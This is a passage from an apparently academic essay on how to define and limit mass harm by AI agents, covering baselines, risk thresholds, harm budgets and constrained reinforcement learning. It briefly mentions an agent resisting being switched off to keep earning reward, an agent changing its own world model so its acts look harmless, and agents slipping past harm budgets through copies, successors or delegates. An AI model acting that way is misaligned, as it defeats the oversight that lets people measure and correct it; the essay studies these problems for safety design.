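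Lindner and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. A reward large enough to protect the finished task may also be large enough to make the agent ignore damage the task causes. Many tasks, such as running a factory, are never finished. An agent that keeps earning reward after completing its work has a reason to resist being switched off. They call for a new baseline, perhaps based on a diagram of causes and effects, that would allow the agent to close the door but not to put the vase back. It would stop the agent from undoing the effects of reaching the goal but let it undo its other effects. They acknowledge that this works only for tasks with a definite goal.

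*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) looks at timing instead. Closing a door a minute after opening it is usually harmless, but reversing an old change can do severe harm because other people have made decisions that depend on it. An agent that drained a marsh forty years ago should not flood it again if a town now stands there. Naiff and Goel therefore consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for a limited period and compares the result with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would then have a reason to clean up after itself within the period but not to undo older changes. They note that this comparison would still not count harm that arrives after the period ends.

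For a ban on mass harm, the inaction baseline seems the better starting point, provided that the agent cannot offset killings with rescues. The stepwise baseline solves an incentive problem by ignoring what the agent has already done, but a criterion for accumulated harm has to count those past actions.

### When doing nothing is deadly

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is reasonably safe. Lindner and colleagues observe that this assumption fails on a motorway, where a car that nobody steers will crash. Measuring inaction from when the agent started does not help if the agent took the wheel while the car was moving. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed a milder form of the problem on a winding road. If doing nothing would cause a crash at every bend, the agent can spill coffee all over the car without a penalty.

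How much harm the water agent caused depends on what "doing nothing" means. If the agent is in charge and stops working, the pumps may stop too, and thousands could die. Compared with that, the 300 decisions that killed 12,000 people look like part of a successful rescue. If nobody had deployed the agent, engineers would have run the pumps and those 12,000 people would be alive. Marklund and colleagues use this second baseline, a world in which people carry on without the agent. They also cite a related 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, in which the baseline is an agent that always hands the decision to a human.

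Even a harmless baseline, such as doing nothing, can discourage useful acts. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, based a set of simulated worlds on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. Their method penalizes side effects by comparing each act with doing nothing. In one world, a vat with a person trapped inside stood on the agent's shortest route. An agent rewarded only for reaching its goal smashed the vat and freed the person 98.7% of the time. Adding the side-effect penalty reduced this to 0.3%, because the person would also have stayed trapped if the agent had done nothing, so the agent was penalized for smashing the vat but not for leaving them there. When the agent was also rewarded for considering the other person's situation, the rescue rate rose to 99.8%.

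The agent that leaves the person in the vat has not violated a ban on mass harm. *RLVP* (2026) also warns against relying on penalties alone, and reports that training with a penalty and no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run.

Researchers have since applied stepwise comparison to agents built on language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses several overseers, which may be smaller models, to score each proposed act against a cautious default chosen anew in every state. The method adjusts the strength of the penalty after losses are observed, but the default still starts from the state that the agent's earlier acts have produced.

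### Four agents in a row

A baseline that covers everything one agent does can still reset when another agent takes over. Marklund and colleagues start their baseline from the state of the world when an agent becomes available. They do not discuss repeated deployment, so the following figures only illustrate how their definition would handle it.

Suppose a company deploys four agents in succession. As in the paper's grid example, the baseline value starts at 7.8, and the orthogonal value, which is the value of a world unrelated to human preferences, is 0. Each agent destroys 20% of the remaining gap between the two. The orthogonal value stays at 0 because it does not depend on the state in which an agent starts. At η = 0.5, an agent counts as catastrophic if it destroys at least half of the gap that exists when it starts.

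| Agent | Baseline value it starts from | Cut-off at η = 0.5 | Value it leaves | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.80 | 3.90 | 6.24 | Not catastrophic |
| Second | 6.24 | 3.12 | 4.99 | Not catastrophic |
| Third | 4.99 | 2.50 | 3.99 | Not catastrophic |
| Fourth | 3.99 | 2.00 | 3.19 | Not catastrophic |

Together they have destroyed 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, of the original gap. A single agent that did this would be catastrophic at η = 0.5. None of the four agents is catastrophic, because each takes the damaged world as its baseline, and the cut-off falls as the baseline does. If each agent instead destroyed 49% of the remaining gap, just under the limit, only about 7% of the original gap would remain after four deployments.

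The example assumes that people rebuild nothing between deployments. If they restored a fifth of the original gap each time, the damage would accumulate more slowly or not at all.

If the original baseline were kept, the examiner would see the loss but could blame the wrong agent. With the cut-off fixed at 3.9, the fourth agent fails and the first passes, although the first destroyed 1.56 units of value and the fourth only 0.80. A fifth agent that changed nothing would also fail, because the world it inherited is already worth 3.19. A fixed baseline therefore measures the combined effect of the whole series, and the examiner still needs to know each agent's own contribution to decide which to withdraw.

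Someone also has to decide when one agent ends and the next begins. Companies update software often, and each update could count as a new agent with a new baseline. If a monthly update reset the baseline and each version destroyed 20% of the remaining gap, about 7% of the original gap would be left after a year, even though all twelve versions had passed.

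## Limits on the risk of mass harm, and how small risks accumulate

Each of the four agents in the last example did a known amount of damage, but in practice an agent rarely knows its results so exactly. A water company that changes its filters may know only that there is a small chance of a fatal mistake. The criterion accounts for this uncertainty through its risk limit, ε.

### Why the limit can't be zero

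A limit of zero would forbid nearly every act, as the example of driving in A's town showed. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that this is because nearly every claim about the world has some chance of being true, given anyone's evidence, even the claim that flipping a particular switch will start a chain of events that kills thousands. A proof that the switch is safe doesn't reduce the chance to zero, because the proof may contain a mistake. An agent that people depend on can't avoid the problem by doing nothing.

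So ε has to be greater than zero, and small risks then accumulate much as small harms do. If each act has a probability ε of causing mass harm and the acts are independent, the probability of at least one disaster in n acts is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Number of acts | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 7,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
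| 46,000 | 99% |

A program that takes 1,000 such decisions a day reaches 7,000 in a week.

Small risks of mass harm may accumulate with nothing to observe until the disaster happens, whereas someone can at least watch the total rise when the harms are certain to occur. An agent that has taken 5,000 of these risks and been lucky has caused no disaster, but its next act is exactly as dangerous as its first.

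A much lower ε helps only if someone can check that an agent meets it. To keep the chance of disaster below 1% over a million acts, the limit must be about 1 in 100 million per act. An examiner would need about 300 million independent trials without a disaster to be 95% confident, from testing alone, that an agent meets that limit.

### When the risks are connected

The formula assumes that the risks are independent, but often they aren't. A thousand copies of one program share the same mistakes, and so do a thousand decisions based on the same faulty map.

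Suppose that each of 7,000 acts carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, but the risks are related in different ways:

| Relation between the risks | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| At most one of the acts can go wrong | 70% |
| Independent | 50% |
| A shared flaw, with a 1% chance of being present, makes each act's risk 1 in 100 | 1% |
| Either every act goes wrong or none does | 0.01% |

The average number of disasters is 0.7 in every row. A connection between the risks therefore makes a first disaster less likely but makes more disasters likely after it. If the shared flaw is present, the agent will cause about 70 disasters, or 700,000 deaths at 10,000 deaths each. Anyone who cares only about whether a disaster ever happens should prefer connected risks, but independent risks are better for those who fear the worst case.

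Testing is also more useful against a shared flaw. If 500 acts pass without a disaster, the probability that the flaw is present falls from 1% to about 1 in 15,000. With independent risks of a known size, the same 500 acts reveal nothing about the next one. (This assumes that the tests resemble real use, and that a disaster during testing would be a simulated one.)

### Two skiers

The best-known problem about combining risks comes from a case that Smith and Jackson used against absolute moral bans in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him first. Under your moral theory, you ought to shoot a skier who is doing this deliberately, but you may never shoot one who is unaware of the danger. You can't tell which kind either skier is.

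Suppose the theory permits a shot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5%. For each skier the chance is 4%, and the two chances are independent. You may then shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But if you shoot both, the chance that at least one was innocent is

2p − p² = 2 × 0.04 − 0.04² = 0.0784

or 7.84%, which is above the limit. The theory permits each shot and forbids the pair.

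One could reply that the theory only has to judge each shot separately. A second version of the case addresses this reply by supposing that you are such a good shot that one bullet can kill both skiers. The theory forbids that single shot because it carries the whole 7.84% risk, but still permits firing two bullets. The same thing happens with mass harm. If ε is 5% and opening each of two dams has a 4% chance of drowning 10,000 people, an agent may open them one after the other but may not open both with one command, even though the people in the valleys are in the same danger either way.

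### Too little, too much or no agreement

Huemer asks how an absolute ban applies to an act that might violate it. If the ban applies only when a violation is certain, it will almost never apply, and it allows an agent to accept a 99% chance of killing a million people for a large enough benefit. If it applies whenever a violation is possible, it forbids nearly everything. If it applies above a fixed probability, it faces the problem raised by the skiers example.

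A fixed probability violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is acceptable to do A whether or not you do B, and acceptable to do B whether or not you do A, then it is acceptable to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases where the acts interfere with each other. Suppose a bomb disposal expert can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but the bomb explodes if she cuts both. Cutting the red wire is then acceptable only if she leaves the blue one alone. The two shots on the mountain do not interfere, since neither makes the other more dangerous.

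Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* proves that a more sophisticated limit would not help any theory that judges an act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, regardless of the alternatives. No such theory can do all four of these things: give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, forbid some acts that are not certain to break the ban, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. This is because permitted risks can be added together until the series has the same possible outcomes, with the same probabilities, as a forbidden act. The proof covers limits on the probability of harm, its average amount, and its variance.

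A theory can avoid this problem by taking an agent's alternatives into account, for example by forbidding any act that is more wrongful than necessary. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, argues that most theories considered absolutist actually work this way. A ban on mass harm does not, at least as it is usually worded, because an agent violates it by causing mass harm in even one situation, whatever else it could have done there.

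It can also avoid the problem by fixing the level at which people may describe conduct, so that a series never counts as equivalent to a single act. A criterion for mass harm already does this when it specifies the unit of evaluation. If the unit is one act, each of the 7,000 acts passes and the criterion does not evaluate the series. This is consistent, but the series still carries a 50% chance of disaster.

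Huemer objects that applying the limit to the whole series instead would shut down the courts. Suppose the limit is 5% and courts convict people only if the chance of their innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 1 in 20,000, a far stricter standard than any real court uses. Even then, the chance of having convicted at least one innocent person can pass 5% after little more than 1,000 convictions. It is also unclear whose earlier risks should count. If everybody's count, each jury must demand more proof than the last. If only a juror's own count, a juror who has already convicted someone on a 4% doubt needs stronger evidence than a fellow juror who has never convicted anyone.

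The objection to limiting the whole series is weaker against a ban on mass harm. Any large court system will convict some innocent people, but many useful services can run for decades with little chance of killing 10,000 people at once. Deciding whose risks count is just as hard as before, particularly for a program that runs in thousands of copies.

### A limit for each possible victim

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch tried to save the fixed limit by applying it to the risk each person faces, rather than the risk that anyone at all will be a victim. They argued that bans on harm exist because individuals have claims against being harmed. Each skier bears a 4% risk of being shot while innocent, whether you shoot one or both. On their view, you may therefore shoot both, with either one bullet or two.

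This answers the original case, but the problem recurs when two acts endanger the same person. If a skier bears a 4% risk from each of two independent acts, that skier's total risk is again 7.84%. Huemer grants that such cases are less common, and that a criminal court may be nearly certain to punish some innocent person each year while exposing each person to very little risk.

His stronger objection concerns a soldier in a just war who can end it in several ways. He may not expose any innocent person to a risk above 10%. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million civilians. Each inhabitant of the ten cities bears a risk of exactly 10%, which is within the limit. Under this limit, the soldier must spare the brother and destroy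 the city.

Lee-Stronach raises a different difficulty, about whom you owe the duty to. The reply works if you owe it to each particular person. But if you owe it to whoever turns out to be harmed, the chance that somebody is harmed counts, and the problem in the skier case returns.

A limit on each person's risk does not prevent mass harm. Suppose nobody may bear a risk above 1 in 1,000. An agent that supplies 50 million people with water could then kill 50,000 of them without breaking the limit, provided that chance selects the victims. That is five times a threshold of 10,000 deaths, yet it infringes no individual's claim. The limit also doesn't distinguish this from a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 50 million will die, because each customer's risk is the same in both cases. Concern about mass harm is about the total number of people harmed, whoever they are, so it doesn't require groups to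 have claims of their own, which Aboodi, Borer and Enoch deny they have.

Other ways of justifying risk to individuals have a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes Sven Ove Hansson, who would accept a risk to a person if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The entry points out that if everybody accepts small risks of this kind, a few people will almost certainly suffer catastrophic harm while many others gain a little. In a large enough population, more than 10,000 people can suffer that harm.

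A limit per person could still be useful alongside a limit on the total. It would protect a village of 90 people, because an agent could do anything to them without coming near a total limit of 10,000 deaths.

### A limit derived from dominance

Anyone who sets a fixed limit also has to explain why it should be 5% and not 4%. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives a figure from a principle that hardly anyone disputes, which is that one should not choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second dominates the first, although the first pays more when the coin lands heads, and it is hard to find a reason to choose the first.

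Tarsney applies this to a man who has a ticket for a big game and half remembers promising to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. Breaking a promise is absolutely wrong on his moral theory, so it ranks below every ordinary outcome, and keeping one ranks above them all:

| | He promised | He did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Help with the painting | +∞ | +5 |
| Go to the game | −∞ | +20 |

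If the chance that he promised is 50% or more, painting dominates. If it is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of reaching +20 and painting only a 49% chance, so painting no longer dominates. The limit on the risk of breaking the promise is therefore 0.5. This limit can be lower when other things are uncertain. If there is a one in three chance that his team will lose and the game will be worth −10 to him, the limit falls to 0.4.

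The figure has a justification, but it would let an agent accept a 49% chance of killing 10,000 people. Tarsney agrees that such a limit looks much too lax for grave matters, such as a judge's duty not to punish the innocent. He treats it as the minimum that rationality requires, and a moral theory may add stricter rules. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would need a different justification.

The derivation also relies on the +∞. For mass harm, this would make dropping a plan that would have killed 10,000 people better than any ordinary good. If dropping the plan is worth +5 whether or not it was deadly, then dropping it dominates only when the deaths are certain. Tarsney reports that the +∞ is unnecessary if the agent is uncertain enough about everything else that affects the value of its options. The limit can then be close to zero, but it depends on how uncertain the agent is.

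Tarsney proposes judging each simple choice separately, a view he calls Minimalism. On this view, a series of choices has no risk of its own to compare with the limit, so two shots are permissible together if each is permissible alone. He thinks this fits how absolute bans work, since a person who may never lie may not lie even to avoid telling five lies later. He counts shooting two skiers with one bullet as two choices carried out in one movement, because the shooter could have spared either one.

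This gives an odd result when you can only shoot both skiers or neither. The limit forbids shooting both, because that is now a single choice with a 7.84% risk. You may therefore kill both with one bullet only if you were also able to kill them separately. Tarsney accepts that this is a real drawback, and argues that an absolutist has to accept a drawback of this kind somewhere.

His argument starts from an agent who may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. If she may do so once, then a thousand people may each do so once, and she may do so a thousand times in her life. It is then almost certain (about 99.996% if the risks are independent) that she kills someone. It should make no difference if she takes all the risks in one afternoon, with one button, or as one choice. Nor should it matter if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people die,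 or if she knows their names. But then she may knowingly kill ten people to save 10,000, which an absolute ban on killing innocent people was supposed to rule out. Tarsney would reject the step where a thousand choices become one. He finds it less plausible to object earlier, when she takes all the risks herself, since that would make a risk wrong for her merely because she had used up more of a lifetime's allowance than someone else.

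Minimalism is consistent and may be the best that an absolutist can do, but it gives little protection against mass harm. It applies to each act separately, so an examiner who adopted it would approve all 7,000 acts with a 1 in 10,000 risk each, even though together they carry an even chance of disaster.

### Anton's Game

So far the agent has not known how its earlier gambles turned out. In *Anton's Game*, Lazar (2016) asks what difference knowing makes. Anton will kill a victim unless you flip a coin for him. If you keep flipping whenever the game continues, the expected number of deaths over the whole game is one, although there is no upper limit on how many people may die.

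Lazar's *Ethics and Expectations* describes a version with a tram. If you do nothing, the tram kills whoever is on the track ahead. If you pull a lever, it goes at random down one of two other tracks. On one, it stops. The other loops back to the junction. If the tram takes the loop, it kills the people on the track, a villain replaces the dead with new victims, and you face the same choice again.

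Suppose there are 1,000 people on the track ahead, 1,000 on the loop and nobody on the track where the tram stops, and that the lever gives each of those last two tracks a chance of one half. If you always pull, the expected number of deaths is

1,000 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 1,000

At the start, the chance of ten loops in a row, and so of 10,000 deaths, is about 1 in 1,000. After nine loops, 9,000 people are dead, and the chance that the next pull will bring the total to 10,000 is one half. But that pull has the same possible further outcomes, at the same odds, as the first, so an agent that considers only future consequences has as much reason to pull the lever the tenth time as the first.

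Philosophers of war disagree about a similar question, whether soldiers already lost should affect the decision to fight on. Jeff McMahan generally thinks that only the future matters. Cécile Fabre and Darrel Moellendorf think that the total losses permissible in a war are fixed at the outset, and that no more sacrifices are allowed once that total is reached. Lazar considers this too severe. In his game, a single unlucky flip would reach the limit, and you would have to let the next victim die even though flipping again was no worse a gamble than before.

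His objection is persuasive about what a person at the lever should do, but it doesn't show that past harm is irrelevant to a threshold criterion, which has a different purpose. Ignoring past harm here amounts to applying θ to each pull separately, in which case no pull carries any risk of mass harm. If θ instead applies to everything an agent does, the 9,000 deaths are part of H, and the tenth pull carries a 50% risk of mass harm.

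### Treating small risks as zero

Some theories tell the agent to treat a risk below the limit as zero, which goes further than permitting it. Barrington shows that the verdict then depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Two military commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile and must never kill civilians. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and the theory ignores any possibility with a probability below 0.3%. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people in it, so he may not fire. If Doris's goes astray, it will hit one of two buildings, which hold 99 and 101 people. Each building has a 0.2% chance of being hit, so she ignores both possibilities and fires.

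One can divide a risk into any number of smaller possibilities. If a disaster can happen in 200 equally likely ways, a 50% chance of disaster consists of 200 possibilities at 0.25% each. Lowering the cut-off when there are more possibilities doesn't solve the problem, because one can divide the good outcomes too. Adding a free lottery ticket to a permitted test would then add possible outcomes, which would lower the cut-off and forbid the test.

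A limit on P(H ≥ θ) avoids this fault because it adds up the probabilities of all the ways of reaching the threshold before comparing the total with ε. Barrington recommends the same step for absolute bans in general. On this approach, one rejects any act whose total probability of breaking the ban is too high, then chooses the best of the remaining acts, counting every possibility in full.

An agent needs to count every possibility because it has no reason to reduce a risk it treats as zero. In one of Barrington's cases, a theory lets a clinician ignore risks below 1 in 500,000. She can use an ordinary vaccine with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient or a pink one that is a hundred times as dangerous. Both risks are below the threshold, so the theory gives her no reason to prefer the ordinary vaccine. In another case, a man ignores the 1 in 365 chance that his housemate is at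 home, so he turns down a bet that costs a penny and pays a billion dollars if the housemate is there. Similarly, an agent that ignored a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 20,000 people would consider a $1,000 safety valve a waste of money, even though the valve would save two lives on average.

Ignoring small probabilities also means ignoring how large the harm would be. Barrington notes that if the chance of hitting a pedestrian on the way to work is small enough to ignore, it is still small enough in a car wired to set off all the world's nuclear weapons on impact. Adding up the probabilities first does not fix this, because P(H ≥ θ) is the same for a given chance of 10,000 deaths as for the same chance of eight billion.

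### Limits on expected harm

Many writers would drop the fixed probability and weigh harms by how likely they are. In *In dubious battle*, Lazar considers whether the ethics of killing should use this approach or a standard like the criminal court's "beyond a reasonable doubt", and decides against the standard. On Huemer's version, if a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight p × W. Verdicts then change gradually with the probability, so there is no probability limit to justify. But W has to be finite, so a large enough benefit can outweigh even certain mass harm, which means mass harm is no longer banned outright.

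A compromise in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the ban by capping benefits. Suppose saving lives is worth at most 100, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Then no rescue can justify a certain killing, but a large one can justify a risk of up to 10%. However, this view has the same problem as the skiers case. If two acts each carry an 8% risk and save enough people to be worth 95, each is permissible when judged alone, since 95 − 80 = 15. But the two are impermissible when judged together, because their benefits are worth at most 100 and their risks count for 160. Lee-Stronach, who developed a theory of this kind with Lazar, accepts that it needs a principled answer to whether to judge single acts or whole sequences.

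A designer could also keep a firm limit but apply it to expected harm, the average of the possible harms weighted by their probabilities. Expected harms add across acts whether or not the risks are connected. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths is one expected death, so 7,000 such acts add up to 7,000 expected deaths, even if all the risks come from one shared flaw. Expected harm also stays the same when outcomes are divided more finely, as with Boris and Doris, who each cause 0.4 expected deaths. A limit on each act still lets the total grow with the number of acts, but the designer can calculate that total without knowing how the risks are related.

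Expected harm does not single out mass harm, though. With θ at 10,000 deaths, a limit of 100 expected deaths per act and a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 often disagree:

| Act | Expected deaths | Limit on expected deaths | Limit on the risk of mass harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,999 deaths for certain | 9,999 | Fails | Passes |
| 1 in 200 chance of 10,000 deaths | 50 | Passes | Fails |
| 1 in 20,000 chance of 8 billion deaths | 400,000 | Fails | Passes |
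| 1 in 100 million chance of 8 billion deaths | 80 | Passes | Passes |

Using both limits together catches the first three acts but not the last, which risks killing everyone on Earth. The chance is tiny for a single act, but an agent that performed 1,000 such acts a day, with independent risks, would have about a 1 in 275 chance of killing everyone within a year.

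## Running totals, harm budgets and whole-policy criteria

A limit on each act, whether on harm or on risk, lets the total grow because nobody adds the acts up. The most direct repair is a harm budget, a fixed total of harm on which every act draws and which nobody refills. The budget b starts just below the threshold, and each act has to fit into what remains:

- At the start, b = θ − 1.
- The agent may do act a only if H(a) ≤ b.
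- After the act, b falls by H(a).

For the water agent, b starts at 9,999 deaths. Each of its money-saving decisions kills 40 people, so it can make 249 of them, which kill 9,960 people in total. That leaves b at 39, which is too low for another decision, so the agent has to stop saving money this way after 20 years and nine months.

A budget also removes the advantage of dividing a harm into small steps. Under a per-step threshold that permits up to 9,999 deaths, an agent could kill 499,950 people in fifty steps. Under a budget with the same limit, it could kill at most 9,999 in total, however many steps it took.

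### A limit on the average

Computer scientists study budgets like this as constrained Markov decision processes. These are the usual models of states, acts and chance, with a ceiling on some cost that the agent runs up along the way. In the form given by Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, the agent does its task as well as it can, subject to

E[ Σ γᵗ · l(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where l is the harm done at step t, d is the budget and γ is a discount factor below 1. The limit therefore applies to the expected discounted harm.

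Discounting makes this limit much weaker than the water agent's budget. If γ is 0.99 per month, 40 deaths a month forever have a discounted total of 40 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 4,000. That is well within a budget of 9,999, but the actual death toll reaches 10,000 in the twenty-first year and keeps growing. Some researchers instead limit the long-run average cost per step. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) note in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that a limit on discounted cost does not necessarily enforce the corresponding limit on the average. Limiting the average is no better for preventing mass harm, because a steady 40 deaths a month keeps the average at 40 while the total eventually passes any threshold.

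Budgeting by expected deaths causes a different problem. Suppose a severe drought has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, and the agent's policy would kill nine million people in a drought and nobody otherwise. The expected toll is 9,000, so the policy is within the budget.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives a milder example, in which someone wants to limit the expected share of their time before retirement that they spend broke. If their chance of winning the lottery is below 1 in 11, the best plan within the limit includes squandering the prize. A win is so unlikely that what happens after it hardly affects the average time spent broke.

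A limit on the average can also be too strict. In a case by Moshe Haviv that Chong and colleagues discuss, bad states may take up at most 12.5% of the time on average. Whatever the agent does, there is a 50% chance that it ends up in a part of the system where they take up 20%. Otherwise it can choose between options, and under the more rewarding one they take up 10%. That option seems acceptable, but it would bring the overall average to 15%, so the agent must reject it, even though it already knows when it chooses that it has escaped the worse outcome.

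Chong and colleagues conclude that a limit should cover only the consequences of decisions. For a harm budget, this supports a baseline that leaves out harm the agent could not have prevented.

### A limit on every run

Sootla and colleagues also give a stricter version, which has to hold on every run. They add the remaining budget, z, to the state that the agent observes:

z₀ = d, and zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − l(sₜ, aₜ)) ÷ γ

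The agent must never let z fall below zero. With γ = 1 this is the water agent's running total. (*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, a 2021 paper, uses a similar count in which each step leaves the budget unchanged or lowers it by one unit of damage.)

An agent needs this record to act well. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) study a budget that the agent must stay within at every moment with probability 1. They show that an agent that does not remember its past costs must either be far too cautious or risk exceeding the budget. They also show that the best policies under a limit on expected cost can exceed such a budget by an arbitrarily large amount.

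Sootla and colleagues found a version of this in simulations. In a double-pendulum task, methods that limited only the average produced agents that favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. These agents met the limit on average, but their total safety penalty varied widely between runs. On a simpler pendulum, agents that were given their remaining budget stayed within it in every test run. In a harder task with a simulated robot, a few runs still exceeded the budget.

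None of this prevents an agent from exceeding its budget during training, as Sootla and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent learned by trial and error on a real water supply, its early mistakes would affect real customers. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, avoid trial and error by training on records of past conduct, such as the tracks of ships in the Singapore Strait.

A limit on every run also has the same problem as a zero risk limit. McMahan and Zhu allow an act only if it is certain to keep the total within the budget. Some acts meet this condition in a simulation with a known list of outcomes, but hardly any act affecting a real water supply does.

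One answer is a risk budget, which fixes the total probability of disaster that an agent may run up. If p₁ to pₙ are the risks of n acts, then

P(at least one disaster) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This holds regardless of how the risks are correlated. With a lifetime limit of 1%, the agent may take at most 100 risks of 1 in 10,000. The sum can greatly overstate the total risk. If 7,000 such acts can only go wrong all together, the sum is 70% but the true risk is 0.01%. The sum also covers only disasters caused by single acts, so the agent still needs a harm budget for deaths that accumulate over many acts.

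### When the budget runs out

Once a harm budget is used up, it forbids even acts that nobody would call mass harm. The water agent's budget allowed 249 decisions made only to save money. Suppose the agent has now used all 9,999 deaths and a main bursts. The repair traffic will kill one person in a road accident, so the budget forbids the repair, even if more people will die without water.

The agent could avoid this by keeping a reserve. Brahmanage and Kumar let an agent choose act a in state s only if

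Q(s, a) ≤ b

where Q is the expected cost of the act plus the lowest expected cost of any way of continuing afterwards. Suppose the water agent will have to close three old treatment works in its last years, and each closure will kill at least 500 people. A simple budget lets it spend nearly everything on cheaper filters first. With Q, it has to keep 1,500 deaths in reserve and stop its savings after 212 decisions and 8,480 deaths.

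Even a reserve can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose the budget has 2,000 deaths left and the agent's best option is equally likely to kill nobody or 3,000 people. The expected toll of 1,500 is within the budget, but if 3,000 people die, the agent exceeds it by 1,000. Brahmanage and Kumar find that tracking the exact remaining budget works only when outcomes are certain. For random outcomes, they track a different quantity, which keeps the expected harm within the original limit.

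An agent that gains from harm also has no reason to leave any of its budget unused, so it will look for the acts that gain it the most per death until it reaches the limit. This is a form of the knapsack problem, which involves packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. McMahan and Zhu use the resemblance to prove that planning under their budget is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. With two budgets, perhaps one for deaths and one for lost welfare, even finding a plan that stays within both is NP-hard. This difficulty doesn't make anyone safer, because a good approximate plan can kill nearly as many people as the best one.

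### What the total leaves out

A running total depends on accurate entries. If the examiner estimates 30 deaths for each of 300 decisions when the true figure is 40, the recorded total is 9,000 and the agent never reaches its limit, although the real toll is 12,000. Nobody would detect the error from death statistics for a population of 50 million.

Letting the agent make the estimates itself is worse. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent judged by its own model of the world has an incentive to change the model so that its acts look harmless and it can keep pursuing its goals.

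Counting lives saved can also distort the total. McMahan and Zhu allow negative costs, which they use to represent a vehicle refueling. Refilling a tank is unobjectionable, but an agent that adds the 5,000 people saved by a new treatment plant to its harm budget can then make another 125 deadly savings. A strict harm budget rules this out, but it also eventually stops the hospital program that saves more patients than it kills.

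Copies and successors get around a budget more easily. If the water company divides its network into 50 districts and gives each district's copy of the agent a budget of 9,999 deaths, the copies are together allowed to kill 499,950 people. If the company instead installs a new version with a fresh budget after the 249th decision, that version's 51 decisions kill 2,040 people, leaving 7,959 deaths in its budget. All 300 decisions go ahead, and neither version exceeds its budget.

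An agent can also delegate harm. Naiff and Goel explain that a measure based on what the agent itself can do may miss the powers of a second agent it builds, and that the agent might instead persuade a person to act for it. A single budget for all copies, successors and delegates would close these gaps, but somebody would have to decide which agents and people it covers.

### How privacy accounting adds up small losses

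Data privacy researchers already keep running totals of small privacy losses. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer who regularly sees how many staff are being treated for cancer. Each figure looks harmless, but if the count goes up by one on the day you took off for a medical appointment, the figures together reveal your illness.

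Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. Changing one person's data may then change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^λ, where e is about 2.718 and λ is the privacy loss. (The literature writes ε for λ, which would be confusing next to the risk limit.)

Basic composition adds the losses up, so k queries with a loss of λ each cost at most k × λ. Advanced composition gives a lower total for long series of queries, in return for a small probability q that the guarantee fails. In Steinke's version, the total is

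λ × √(2k × ln(1/q)) + ½ × k × λ²

With λ = 0.01 and q at one in a million, this gives:

| Queries | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 103 |

Going from 100 to 10,000 queries multiplies the basic total by 100 but the advanced total by only 11, close to the square root of 100. For ten queries, the basic total is lower. At a million queries, the second term of the formula makes up about half the advanced total, which then grows more nearly in proportion to the number of queries. *Advanced Probabilistic Couplings for Differential Privacy*, a 2016 paper, gives a slightly looser formula with the same trade-off between slower growth and a higher chance of failure.

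The slower growth is possible because the privacy loss from a single answer is random and can be negative. Sometimes the noise makes a false conclusion look more likely than the true one, and such answers partly cancel the revealing ones. When λ is 0.01, the largest possible loss from one query is 0.01, but Steinke shows the average is at most 0.00005. In his example, the worst total occurs only if the noise falls on the same side in all k answers, which has a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ.

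Deaths do not cancel in this way. The water agent's 300 decisions kill 12,000 people, not about 693 (40 × √300). The lower figure would be right only if later decisions revived people killed by earlier ones, or if the examiner subtracted strangers whose lives the agent saved. A harm budget therefore needs the equivalent of basic composition.

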